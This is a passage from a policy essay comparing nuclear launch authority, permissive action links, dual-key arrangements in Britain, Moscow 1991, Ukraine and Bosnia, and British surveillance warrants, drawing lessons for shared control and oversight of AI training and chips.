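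Major Christopher Picinni, whose unit handles the codes, told Wiese that several centres can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, and that an airborne command post can launch the missiles by radio if all the crews are compromised. These rules restrain the crews but not the president. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later campaigned for tighter controls, recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that there was "no latitude to question an order".

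### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver analysed the conflict between these requirements as the always/never dilemma. Each extra lock or approval makes a wrongful launch less likely but adds another way for a proper order to fail. In the opening section's arithmetic, a wrongful launch corresponds to capture and a failed order to paralysis.

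Engineers can set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental detonation. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance that it detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. The chapter gives no such figure for deliberate misuse by people. The safeguards against misuse are staff screening, coded locks and the two-person rule.

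### Locks for weapons in Europe

The United States developed the coded locks because officials worried about the weapons it kept at its allies' bases. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO sites late in 1960 and recommended electronic devices to improve American custody of the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

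In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a deranged individual
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

He warned that the available equipment could not fully achieve the last. A week later Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The programme covered every nuclear weapon already sent or due to go to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The Joint Committee supported locks in general but feared a decision to fit them to all weapons before anyone had experience of operating them.

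The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Most of the first ones were electromechanical switches inside the weapon's circuits. On some bombs, a simpler combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug. The protection these locks gave depended on who held the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level of command they chose, and could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then make the weapon ready as fast as before.

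*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites these locks as a precedent for shared control of training runs and describes them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals". The technical accounts do not support that as a general description. The Department of Defense defines the lock by its code and does not mention a number of people. It covers the two-person rule separately in the same chapter, adding that each person must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized act. The U.S. Air Force also lists the two as different kinds of measure, the lock as mechanical and the rule as concerned with personnel. Some later combination locks are a partial exception because they let two people each hold half the code, but that was a choice about custody, and one person could hold the whole code for other locks.

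The two-person rule and the permissive action link also stop different people. Two guards who conspire to use a bomb can defeat the two-person rule, but they can't arm the bomb without the code. An officer who knows the code can open the lock alone, and only a second person in the room might prevent it. A permissive action link is a better precedent for a chip that needs a code from outside than for a rule requiring several parties to agree.

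### The dispute over eight zeros

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman force, made the missiles' lock nearly useless by setting the unlock code to eight zeros. He said in IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* that the command did this because it worried more about delays in launching after an order came than about unauthorized launches.

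The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code wheels on the enabling panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, so a crew member just turned a switch beside the wheels. The command installed new panels in 1977, and the March 1978 checklist was the first to include a step for inserting an unlock code.

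According to the command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, the change required "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. This is strong evidence for the most important part of his claim, that the crews already had what they needed to enable the missiles, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if it did not count a permanent setting of zeros as a code, but it would still have left Congress with the wrong impression.

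The all-zeros code controlled the Minuteman missile, not the warhead it carried, as Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000*. The popular version of the story wrongly places the code on a permissive action link, which is a lock inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the same distinction and calls the missile's version the Positive Enable System. Kennedy's 1962 directive did not cover Minuteman. More than a year later, officials were still putting off a decision on Minuteman until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Strategic Air Command therefore did not defy the directive, although it did leave a lock on its own missiles without a secret code.

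The command made the 1977 change to save money by using fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. According to Blair, crews had long been napping anyway, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. To permit sleeping, the command needed a technical barrier to stop the officer who was still awake from acting alone. So operators had weakened both safeguards when they got in the way, and the code became a real safeguard when it allowed the command to run with fewer people.

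An inspector who checked only whether the missiles had locks would have missed the problem. To find it, the inspector would have had to ask who knew the code or watch a crew go through its checklist.

### Should anyone else have to approve?

The main argument for sole authority is that there may be little time to decide. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* traces the present procedure to the threat of sudden Soviet attack. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. If each holder has a 5% chance of being absent, the figure invented for the opening section, requiring one co-signer would raise the risk that no order can be given from 5% to 9.75%, and an attack on Washington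 would raise it much further.

Deterrence adds to the case, because an enemy who expects American leaders to miss the deadline has less to fear from striking first. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also lists civilian control as an advantage of the system, because it keeps the decision out of the military's hands. That argument supports giving the power to civilians, but it doesn't explain why only one of them should hold it.

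Critics reply that a short deadline is dangerous. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and a president who acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. Knight-Boyle adds that such pressure hinders rational thinking. She also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

But the deadline applies only to retaliation. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first may have hours or days to decide, and current law does not require anyone else's consent. Most reform proposals therefore treat first use and retaliation differently, as *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, Dumbacher thinks that changes to the rules for retaliation are unlikely but that a limit on first strikes is possible.

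*Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* describes a proposal by Betts and Waxman to add approvers from within the executive branch. A presidential order would need additional authentication, with formal roles for the defense secretary and the attorney general, who have none now. The president could dismiss either official for refusing, but finding a more willing replacement would take time and attract attention.

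Congress would be a more independent approver. Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, has also sponsored a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized nuclear use. Lieu therefore wants a second authority to consent to nuclear use, but under his AI bill, a single Secretary would only have to consult. The Congressional Research Service traces the nuclear bill to September 2016, and the current versions, H.R. 669 and S. 192, date from 2025. The president would not need Congress's consent after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack, so a president acting in bad faith or on a false alarm could bypass Congress by making that determination.

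Bills in the current Congress also include the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (H.R. 3564) and two that would establish a policy of no first use (H.R. 2603 and S. 1219). The milder H.R. 8902 would, according to its title, direct the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but notification, like consultation, gives nobody a veto.

War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the main objection to all such vetoes. They would matter only in the rare case that advisers had failed to dissuade a determined but irrational president, and they would tilt the system "much too far toward 'never'". This objection is persuasive for retaliation but weaker for first use. A veto on first use would make the threat to strike first less credible, which is a real drawback because the United States has deliberately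 kept that threat open. But a delay of some hours would not leave the country unable to answer an attack.

### Which features depend on the warning time

The case for a single decision-maker depends on those ten minutes, and few uses of AI oversight powers face such a deadline. A regulator deciding whether to license a training run can wait for a second signature. So can states that want to change the rules on AI chips, unless they are fixing a flaw that somebody is already exploiting.

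An emergency shutdown comes closest to the nuclear case, but even then, getting approval may not be the slowest step. OpenAI, for example, spent days tracing the Hugging Face breach. A mistaken shutdown can also be reversed, unlike a missile launch, so it is easier to let one person order an AI system shut down for a short time and require a second approval to keep it off.

Time pressure did less to shape the arrangements lower down the chain. A code held elsewhere could stop whoever physically holds AI chips from using them alone. Requiring votes from any two of several crews is one way to guard against a rogue operator without giving each operator a veto. But copying the crews' procedure for AI would only give a government reliable operators, and it would still have to find a second authority with the right to refuse.

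## Nuclear keys between states and factions: Thor, Moscow 1991 and Ukraine

The crews who launch American missiles all answer to one president, so we can't learn from their keys whether dividing a power restrains a government or a faction inside one. Three other episodes come closer to testing this: Britain and the United States shared control of missiles in England, Soviet leaders who shared launch authority turned against one another in 1991, and Ukraine was then left with nuclear missiles that only Moscow could launch.

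### British missiles with American warheads

From 1958 to 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated sixty Thor missiles, American-built rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead up to 2,300 miles. Twenty British squadrons manned the missiles and American personnel maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. The United States had wanted to man the sites itself, which was politically awkward for the British government. President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan reached a compromise in March 1957, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The RAF would run the weapon system, and the United States would keep control of the warheads, as an American law, the McMahon Act, required.

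Britain controlled the Thor rocket and supplied the RAF crew to launch it, while the United States controlled the warhead. A nuclear launch needed an officer from each side, so either government could veto it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) calls this arrangement dual-key control.

Both vetoes depended on the two countries staying on good terms. The American custodians worked on British soil, and in a serious quarrel British troops could presumably have overpowered them. The warheads were safe mainly because Britain would have lost its most important ally by taking them. The United States deployed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey on similar terms, keeping custody of the warheads. Worries about this kind of custody led Kennedy to order electronic locks.

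The British veto also applied only to the Thors. American bombers used bases in Britain throughout those years, American submarines with Polaris missiles used Holy Loch in Scotland from March 1961, and Britain had its own nuclear weapons. The dual key could therefore stop either government from using a Thor, but not from starting a nuclear war with other weapons. The American key restrained the host governments much more in Italy and Turkey, which had no nuclear weapons of their own.

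Britain's key to the Thor missiles came with the expense of running them. Hansard (1983) records Lord Kennet asking ministers what it would cost to have an equivalent British "finger on the safety catch" for the American cruise missiles then bound for Britain. Lord Belstead replied that Britain had owned and manned the Thors and had paid for their operation, apart from the American custodial force. He then discussed what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself. He treated a key as something a country gets by buying the weapon, not just by hosting it.

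### Three briefcases in Moscow

The Soviet Union divided launch authority among officials of a single state. *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992) explains that the system's designers wanted the strictest safeguards at the top, because an illicit order from there could launch far more than one weapon. Except in certain extreme wartime conditions, several people had to consent and actively take part before nuclear weapons could be used, including the president, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff (the central military command) and the commanders of the nuclear forces. The General Staff kept the unlock codes and was supposed to release them only when the defence minister told it to, and the minister was supposed to wait for the president.

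In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates evidence that prosecutors later collected from the officers who looked after the president's launch equipment. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded them from Moscow, testified that the command system had three terminals, one each for Gorbachev, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Gorbachev's was in a briefcase that went everywhere with him.

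On 18 August the briefcase was at Foros, on the Crimean coast, where Gorbachev was on holiday. Its duty officers were in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. At 4:32 p.m. they lost every connection except a radio telephone to a local exchange, and soon after five the exchange stopped answering. The senior officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, reported the failure to General Valentin Varennikov, who had come to Foros with the plotters. Varennikov told him that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that the president knew.

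Boldyrev heard the next morning that a rockslide had damaged the cable. He had just learned from the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, so he understood that the rockslide was a cover story. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal back to Moscow, but Boldyrev could not telephone his own men until a deputy chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave permission. That afternoon the crew left Foros and flew to Moscow in the president's plane with a briefcase that no longer worked because its memory had been erased.

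Yazov and Moiseev both supported the coup, so the plotters controlled two of the three terminals and had cut off the third. Under the rules of succession, if Gorbachev died or left office, the military was supposed to activate a backup briefcase for Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the coup's figurehead. The plotters could therefore have come to hold all three keys without stealing or breaking any of them.

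Officers lower down prevented this. Tsypkin reports that the commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed and agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and there is no evidence that Yanaev ever received one. In Tsypkin's view, the officers were reluctant to give a briefcase to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and then answer for it to Gorbachev or to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who was leading the resistance. That motive is believable, but it is a poor safeguard, because the officers might have given a briefcase to a sober successor with better prospects.

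Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have launched nuclear weapons. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the defence industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Both could be right if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov meant the wartime exception that Blair mentions. In that case, anyone who could persuade the General Staff that an attack had begun would not have needed Gorbachev's briefcase to get a launch.

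Early reports made the danger sound greater. In the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeyev described a simpler system in which the chief of staff combined codes from Gorbachev and Yazov, and he thought the plotters had probably obtained Gorbachev's. Accounts also differ on who took the briefcase. Russian Life (2016) reports that Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, left with it on the first day, but according to the prosecutors it stayed with the duty officers until the following afternoon. The Moscow Times and the prosecutors both report that the line went dead at 4:32. The prosecutors' version is the most credible because it comes from the officers who had the briefcase, though those officers had reason to present themselves as helpless rather than obedient.

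The KGB held none of the terminals, but it ran the government's telephone lines, which let it cut off the president's communications regardless of the number of keys. Once in power, Yeltsin apparently left the launch system as it was and broke up the KGB instead. By 2004 the president's bodyguards and communications were both run by a service that answered only to him. US Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September 1991 and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), was not reassured. Blair thought the safeguards had held up well, but conceded that no system can reliably withstand widespread collusion at the very top of a government.

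### Ukraine's search for a veto

The Soviet Union broke up four months after the coup, leaving Ukraine with what Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, calls the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It included 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons. The missile forces had developed as a single system, and their underground command cables ran to Moscow.

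Formally, Ukraine had a veto over their use. Under an agreement of 30 December 1991, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, the Russian president was to decide on nuclear use "by agreement with" the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. He only had to consult the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. A special telephone was to link the four leaders with the joint forces' commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had led the air force during the coup.

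Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, report an allegation that Yeltsin then signed a secret decree allowing the Russian president to order a strike in an emergency without asking the others. The evidence is a remark Kazakhstan's president made to the French foreign minister in January 1992. Whether or not the decree existed, Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov had the authority to launch, and Ukraine had no device to stop them.

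President Leonid Kravchuk wanted Ukraine to be able to block a launch because he feared that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation for one that somebody else had ordered. He raised the idea with his Defence Council in April 1992. Yakiv Aizenberg, whose company Khartron designed missile guidance systems, told the council that a Ukrainian "blocking button" could not work without Russian cooperation. A week later, parliament nevertheless ordered the development of "technical means" to prevent a launch.

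By September, Kravchuk was saying that he and General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, would exchange codes before any launch. Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that these codes probably had no physical effect on the missiles. The procedure would have worked only if Mikhtyuk, after receiving an order from Moscow, had chosen to call Kravchuk first.

Blair gave Ukraine slightly more credit, writing in 1992 that it had acquired a "primitive physical veto" because Kravchuk could cut communications at Mikhtyuk's headquarters in Vinnitsa, through which launch orders normally passed. But Moscow could bypass Vinnitsa in an emergency. The two accounts conflict over whether Kravchuk had anything physical to cut, but in both he could not count on stopping a launch. Cutting a cable had been enough to isolate Gorbachev, but it is much less effective against a missile force, which needs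 other routes for its orders in case an enemy destroys a headquarters.

Ukraine made more progress with the people around the weapons. It paid the support troops, controlled their promotions and asked them to swear allegiance. By the middle of 1993 the guards at the central warhead stores had taken the Ukrainian oath, although the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

Ukraine may have had the chance of a genuine dual key. Its chief of general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, recalled that in 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister, Boris Gromov, offered to leave the missiles where they were, with Russia keeping operational control and Ukraine able to block a launch. Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped the plan. It had already objected to joint operation because Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which Ukraine's leaders were trying to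 escape. Unlike Britain, which could accept a dual key with its closest ally, Ukraine would have had to share one with the country it feared most.

### How long would the locks have held?

Possession of the missiles also raised the opposite question of whether Ukraine could get past the Russian locks and launch the weapons itself. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought it might do so quickly. He wrote that the main remaining task would be to program new targets, and that Ukraine might have a credible deterrent against Moscow "within several months". His estimate assumed that Russia would not intervene. Senior Russian officers told *Time* that Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates of six to eighteen months for gaining control of launches.

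The estimates differ partly because they describe different tasks. The Russian officers were talking about breaking codes, which Ukraine might not have had to do. A factory in Kharkiv, Monolit, had made some of the Soviet devices that blocked unauthorized launches, so Ukraine had engineers who might have been able to adapt or replace the devices. The bombers' weapons were even more vulnerable. Blair believed in 1993 that Ukraine might already have custody of about 670 bomber warheads, and he dismissed the permissive action links on the cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". However, Russia had reportedly removed parts of the cruise missiles' guidance systems, which anyone who unlocked the missiles would still have had to replace.

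Being able to launch the missiles would not have given Ukraine a useful weapon against Russia either. The 46 Ukrainian-built SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, so they could not hit targets in European Russia. The 130 older SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they ran on a toxic, corrosive fuel and were due to wear out in 1998. Ukraine would also have had to replace the warheads after another five to ten years. In 1993 its space agency studied what a lasting force would require, including a new guidance system for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory. It judged all this feasible, at a cost of about $3 billion.

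NTI's *Ukraine* states that the country "never possessed operational control of the weapons". That is correct, but it leaves open whether Ukraine could have gained control. An article in War on the Rocks also says Moscow held the keys, but adds that Ukraine's industry could have established direct control over parts of the arsenal.

Whether Ukraine tried to gain operational control is harder to establish. Time reported little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, Ukraine at first announced that it intended to obtain operational control. But Sinovets and Budjeryn, working later from Ukrainian archives and interviews, found hardly anyone in Kyiv who wanted a nuclear deterrent. In December 1992 the foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine owned the weapons but had refrained from seeking control of the explosive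 devices. Reports from 1993 that Ukrainians were interfering with the command system are hard to distinguish from Russian efforts to spread alarm. The estimate in Time is open to the same suspicion, because a short timetable helped Moscow's case for taking the weapons away.

Russia also had leverage over the arsenal because Ukraine relied on it to service the warheads and the SS-19s. Ukraine's environment minister, Yuri Kostenko, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia had suspended this work a year earlier to pressure Ukraine. Time reported instead that Ukraine had stopped letting the Russian engineers in. Either way, the missiles were deteriorating, and Kravchuk worried that they could become more dangerous than Chernobyl. Ukraine might still have depended on Russia for servicing even after getting past any code, although Russia also needed a Ukrainian factory to service some of its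 own missiles.

Ukraine had no dependable veto over a launch, but it could refuse to give up the weapons, which gave it considerable bargaining power. Early in 1992 Kravchuk halted the transfer of the shorter-range weapons to Russia, and resumed it only after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainians verify their destruction. Ukraine could also have kept out the American inspectors on whom a new arms treaty depended, which helped it become a full party to that treaty. In January 1994 the United States and Russia promised compensation for the nuclear material and offered loosely worded security assurances, and that December Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 showed how little protection the assurances gave.

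Blair wrote in 1992 that technical safeguards hold off an intruder "for only a finite length of time". A lock on a nuclear weapon, or on an AI chip in somebody else's data centre, therefore protects it from whoever physically holds it only for as long as the lock takes to defeat. Whether that is long enough depends on how soon the key holder notices and what it can do in response. A lock that lasts a week is enough if the key holder notices the attempt promptly and can get troops there in a day. In Ukraine's case, Russia had an army across the border and would have had months to use it.

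In 1993 Blair proposed relying less on the locks. He wanted Ukraine to take the warheads off the missiles and store them in depots on its territory, where American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors would watch them continuously. The inspectors would have seen any attempt to break into a warhead long before it succeeded. They would also have given Ukraine the veto it had failed to engineer, because Russia could not have put the warheads back on the missiles without Ukraine knowing.

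## Two approvals required by rule: air strikes in Bosnia and British surveillance warrants

An ordinary rule can enforce a second approval without any lock or secret code, provided that, for example, pilots will not drop bombs until both approvals have arrived. In Bosnia, from 1993 to 1995, NATO aircraft could attack only when the United Nations (UN) and NATO both agreed. Many people blame this rule for the fall of Srebrenica. In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs a judge's approval first. The judges have refused so few requests that they face the opposite criticism, that they sign whatever they receive.

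### Who held the keys in Bosnia

In 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places in Bosnia "safe areas". Lightly armed peacekeepers, supported by NATO aircraft, were to deter attacks on these areas. Air strikes needed approval from the UN as well as NATO, because UN peacekeepers would suffer any reprisals.

The UN key had different holders for different kinds of attack. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's Special Representative, could approve close air support, which meant hitting forces attacking peacekeepers. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali kept the authority to approve air strikes, which could hit a wider range of targets. The head of NATO's Southern Command held the NATO key.

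A request from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica went to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to Sarajevo, then to Zagreb, where the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised Akashi. Officers at any level could stop it. The "dual key" therefore worked like a 5-of-5 rule, because a request needed approval from Tuzla, Sarajevo, Janvier, Akashi and NATO in turn.

### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

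The fullest official account is the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Kofi Annan, who wrote it, had run UN peacekeeping during the crisis, so he was partly judging his own conduct. The Bosnian Serb army attacked early on 6 July, and the Dutch battalion asked for close air support several times.

| When | Reason for the request | What happened to it |
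|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 13:00–14:00 | Tank fire on an observation post | Sarajevo discouraged it |
| 8 July, early afternoon | More fire on the same post | Sarajevo discouraged it |
| 10 July, morning | Tank fire on a UN vehicle | Unclear: no written record that anyone asked |
| 10 July, evening | Serb infantry above the town | Janvier put it off until morning |
| 11 July, 07:45 | Expected air strikes had not come | Delayed or lost on the way to Sarajevo |
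| 11 July, by about 10:00 | Second request of the morning | Akashi approved it at 12:17 |

The first two requests never reached anyone who held a key. The chief of staff in Sarajevo, who was also Dutch, thought Janvier's criteria allowed air power only as a last resort, and on 8 July he preferred to withdraw the soldiers from the post. Akashi, Janvier and Boutros-Ghali were in Geneva that day at a meeting about Bosnia where nobody mentioned the attack. When Akashi returned to Zagreb on 9 July, an aide told him that no request had arrived, which was true because staff in Sarajevo had stopped them all.

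By that evening the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers and were a kilometre from the town. Akashi and Janvier ordered the battalion to block the roads from the south, and warned the Serbs that NATO would attack if they fired on this position. The UN command in Sarajevo sent UN headquarters in Zagreb a written request for air support, to hold in case it was needed. Annan thought the warning might have suggested to the Serbs that they could freely attack the town's Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) defenders if they went around the Dutch.

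On the evening of 10 July, aircraft could have been ready within an hour. Janvier asked what the Dutch government wanted, and it replied that it would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against the hostages they held. He decided to wait because it was dark and pilots might hit the wrong people. The Dutch commander also thought air support would not be useful then, but wanted it ready by 06:00.

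Around midnight the Dutch commander told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at 06:00 unless the Serbs withdrew. He advised the defenders to stay away from the front line. By 07:00 his own troops were in their bunkers waiting for the bombs, while officers in Sarajevo and Zagreb waited to hear that the Serb attack had resumed. The battalion thought the planes would attack unless the Serbs withdrew, but headquarters thought they would attack only if somebody asked.

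The battalion asked at 07:45, but the paperwork did not reach Sarajevo until about 10:00. Accounts differ on whether the cause was an incomplete request, the wrong form or a broken fax line. Aircraft that had been airborne since 06:00 went back to Italy to refuel. The Serbs attacked again at about 11:00, around the time Zagreb received the request, and Akashi approved it at 12:17. He signed the form Sarajevo had sent two days earlier, so the morning's trouble over forms had been unnecessary.

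At 14:07, someone in the town saw a Serb flag go up over a bakery. About half an hour later, two NATO planes dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the air attacks continued. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the attacks, and he did. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. In November 1999, 7,336 people from Srebrenica were still missing.

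### How much was the second key to blame?

The bombs fell almost seven hours after the request at 07:45. The paperwork took more than two hours to reach Sarajevo and about another hour to reach Zagreb. Janvier and Akashi then took about an hour and a quarter to approve the request, and the aircraft arrived more than two hours after that. Only the time in Zagreb was clearly a delay caused by requiring the UN's approval. The United Nations account records no refusal by NATO.

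The earlier refusals probably did more harm than the delay on the last morning. Documents from Serb sources suggest that the attackers at first wanted only part of the enclave, and decided to take all of it when they advanced more easily than expected. Serb officials later told the UN the same thing. They had an interest in making the conquest look unplanned, but UN military observers warned on 9 July that the Serbs' aims might be growing because the UN had barely responded. A faster way of sending requests would not have helped when the officers receiving them didn't want to bomb.

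Annan, who shared their reluctance, feared that bombing would make the UN a party to the war, disrupt aid and provoke reprisals, and that the UN might be unable to stop it once it began. The Serbs had already taken peacekeepers hostage in May and June. According to the National Security Archive, General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN force in Bosnia, explained that they did this both in reaction to air strikes and to prevent more. Neither the Serbs nor the Dutch government held a key, but both could influence the people who did. The Serbs could do so by seizing soldiers, and one telephone call from the Dutch defence minister was enough to end the bombing. Reuters (1995) reported that Akashi defended his decision to stop by saying that the safety of the troops was paramount.

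At a conference recorded by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), participants in these events agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. That seems right, but a single key might not have saved the town. The UN would presumably have refused the same requests if it had held the only key. If NATO had held it, it would probably have attacked sooner, but the Serbs would still have been holding soldiers from one of its member countries.

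### Both keys turned

Later that month, ministers meeting in London warned the Serbs that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a decisive response, including from the air. NATO authorized air strikes to protect Goražde and then extended the plan to other safe areas. Akashi worried that the terms made bombing almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali supported NATO anyway and gave the UN's key to Janvier, a soldier. The writer Florence Hartmann, quoted in FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, points out that between late May and the London meeting, UN commanders could recommend air strikes but only political leaders could authorize them.

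On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so the key had passed to Smith. His experts concluded that the Serbs had fired the round, but some of his troops were still driving through Serb-held territory. Smith telephoned the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, to make sure they could leave. He did not tell Mladić what the experts had found, and he was deliberately vague with the press. At about 20:00, after the troops' departure was secure, he turned his key without consulting his superiors. UN headquarters learned of it six hours later. NATO began its bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, at 03:00 on 30 August.

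The attack still needed both keys, but by then a commander in the field held the UN's key, governments had said publicly what they would do, and the Serbs had fewer peacekeepers within reach. Those changes mattered more than the number of approvals.

UN headquarters also lost some control when the key moved to a commander. Smith and his NATO counterpart had agreed that the bombing would continue until both judged the threat to Sarajevo over, so the UN could not end it alone, although it had been able to prevent it from starting. Akashi told the Serb leader Radovan Karadžić that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". When a UN spokesman said the aim was to cripple the Serb war machine, headquarters was "frankly appalled", because the Security Council had given no such mandate.

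### The British double lock

The British rule, known as the double lock, applies to the most intrusive kinds of surveillance. A Secretary of State first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it (ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament, 2025). For some warrants to hack phones and computers, a police chief makes the first decision instead of the minister.

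The Act requires commissioners to apply the same principles as a court in a judicial review, and to take enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. Such a court asks whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and, where human rights are at stake, proportionate, not simply what it would have decided itself. The minister therefore decides whether to spy on someone, and the commissioner decides whether the minister was entitled to do so. This is weaker than a dual key in which both sides decide for themselves, but much stronger than an American missile crew's check that an order is genuine.

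A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to review the decision. If he also refuses, the warrant cannot be issued.

The judges are legally independent of ministers but rely on them for money and information. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also funds the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) puts the office's budget for 2025/26 at £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. The office had recently reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain documents, the first refusal of its kind by a public authority, and the government released them only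 in September 2024. There is no sign that either problem led a commissioner to approve a bad warrant, but a reviewer can't catch a fault if the applicant leaves out the facts that would reveal it.

### Approval after the event

In an urgent case, the official can issue the warrant without prior approval. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* then requires the official to inform a commissioner, who must decide whether to approve it. For an interception warrant, the commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue.

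If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and nobody can renew it. Those carrying it out must stop as soon as they reasonably can, and the commissioner can order them to destroy what they have collected. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the official renews it and a commissioner approves the renewal. Surveillance already under way therefore ends if either of them fails to act, whereas in Bosnia inaction prevented air strikes from starting.

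On this timetable, a judge would have had to rule on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic by Wednesday 17 June. Without a renewal, the restriction would have ended on Friday 19 June, instead of lasting 18 days.

In 2024, 8.6% of interception warrants (264 of 3,058) and 18.7% of warrants for hacking devices (565 of 3,028) were urgent. Before the double lock, IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016) counted 80 urgent warrants out of 3,059, or 2.6%. The comparison is rough because "urgent" then meant that a senior official had signed the warrant on the minister's behalf. The rise could mean that more cases are truly urgent, or that agencies sometimes use the urgent procedure to avoid waiting for a judge.

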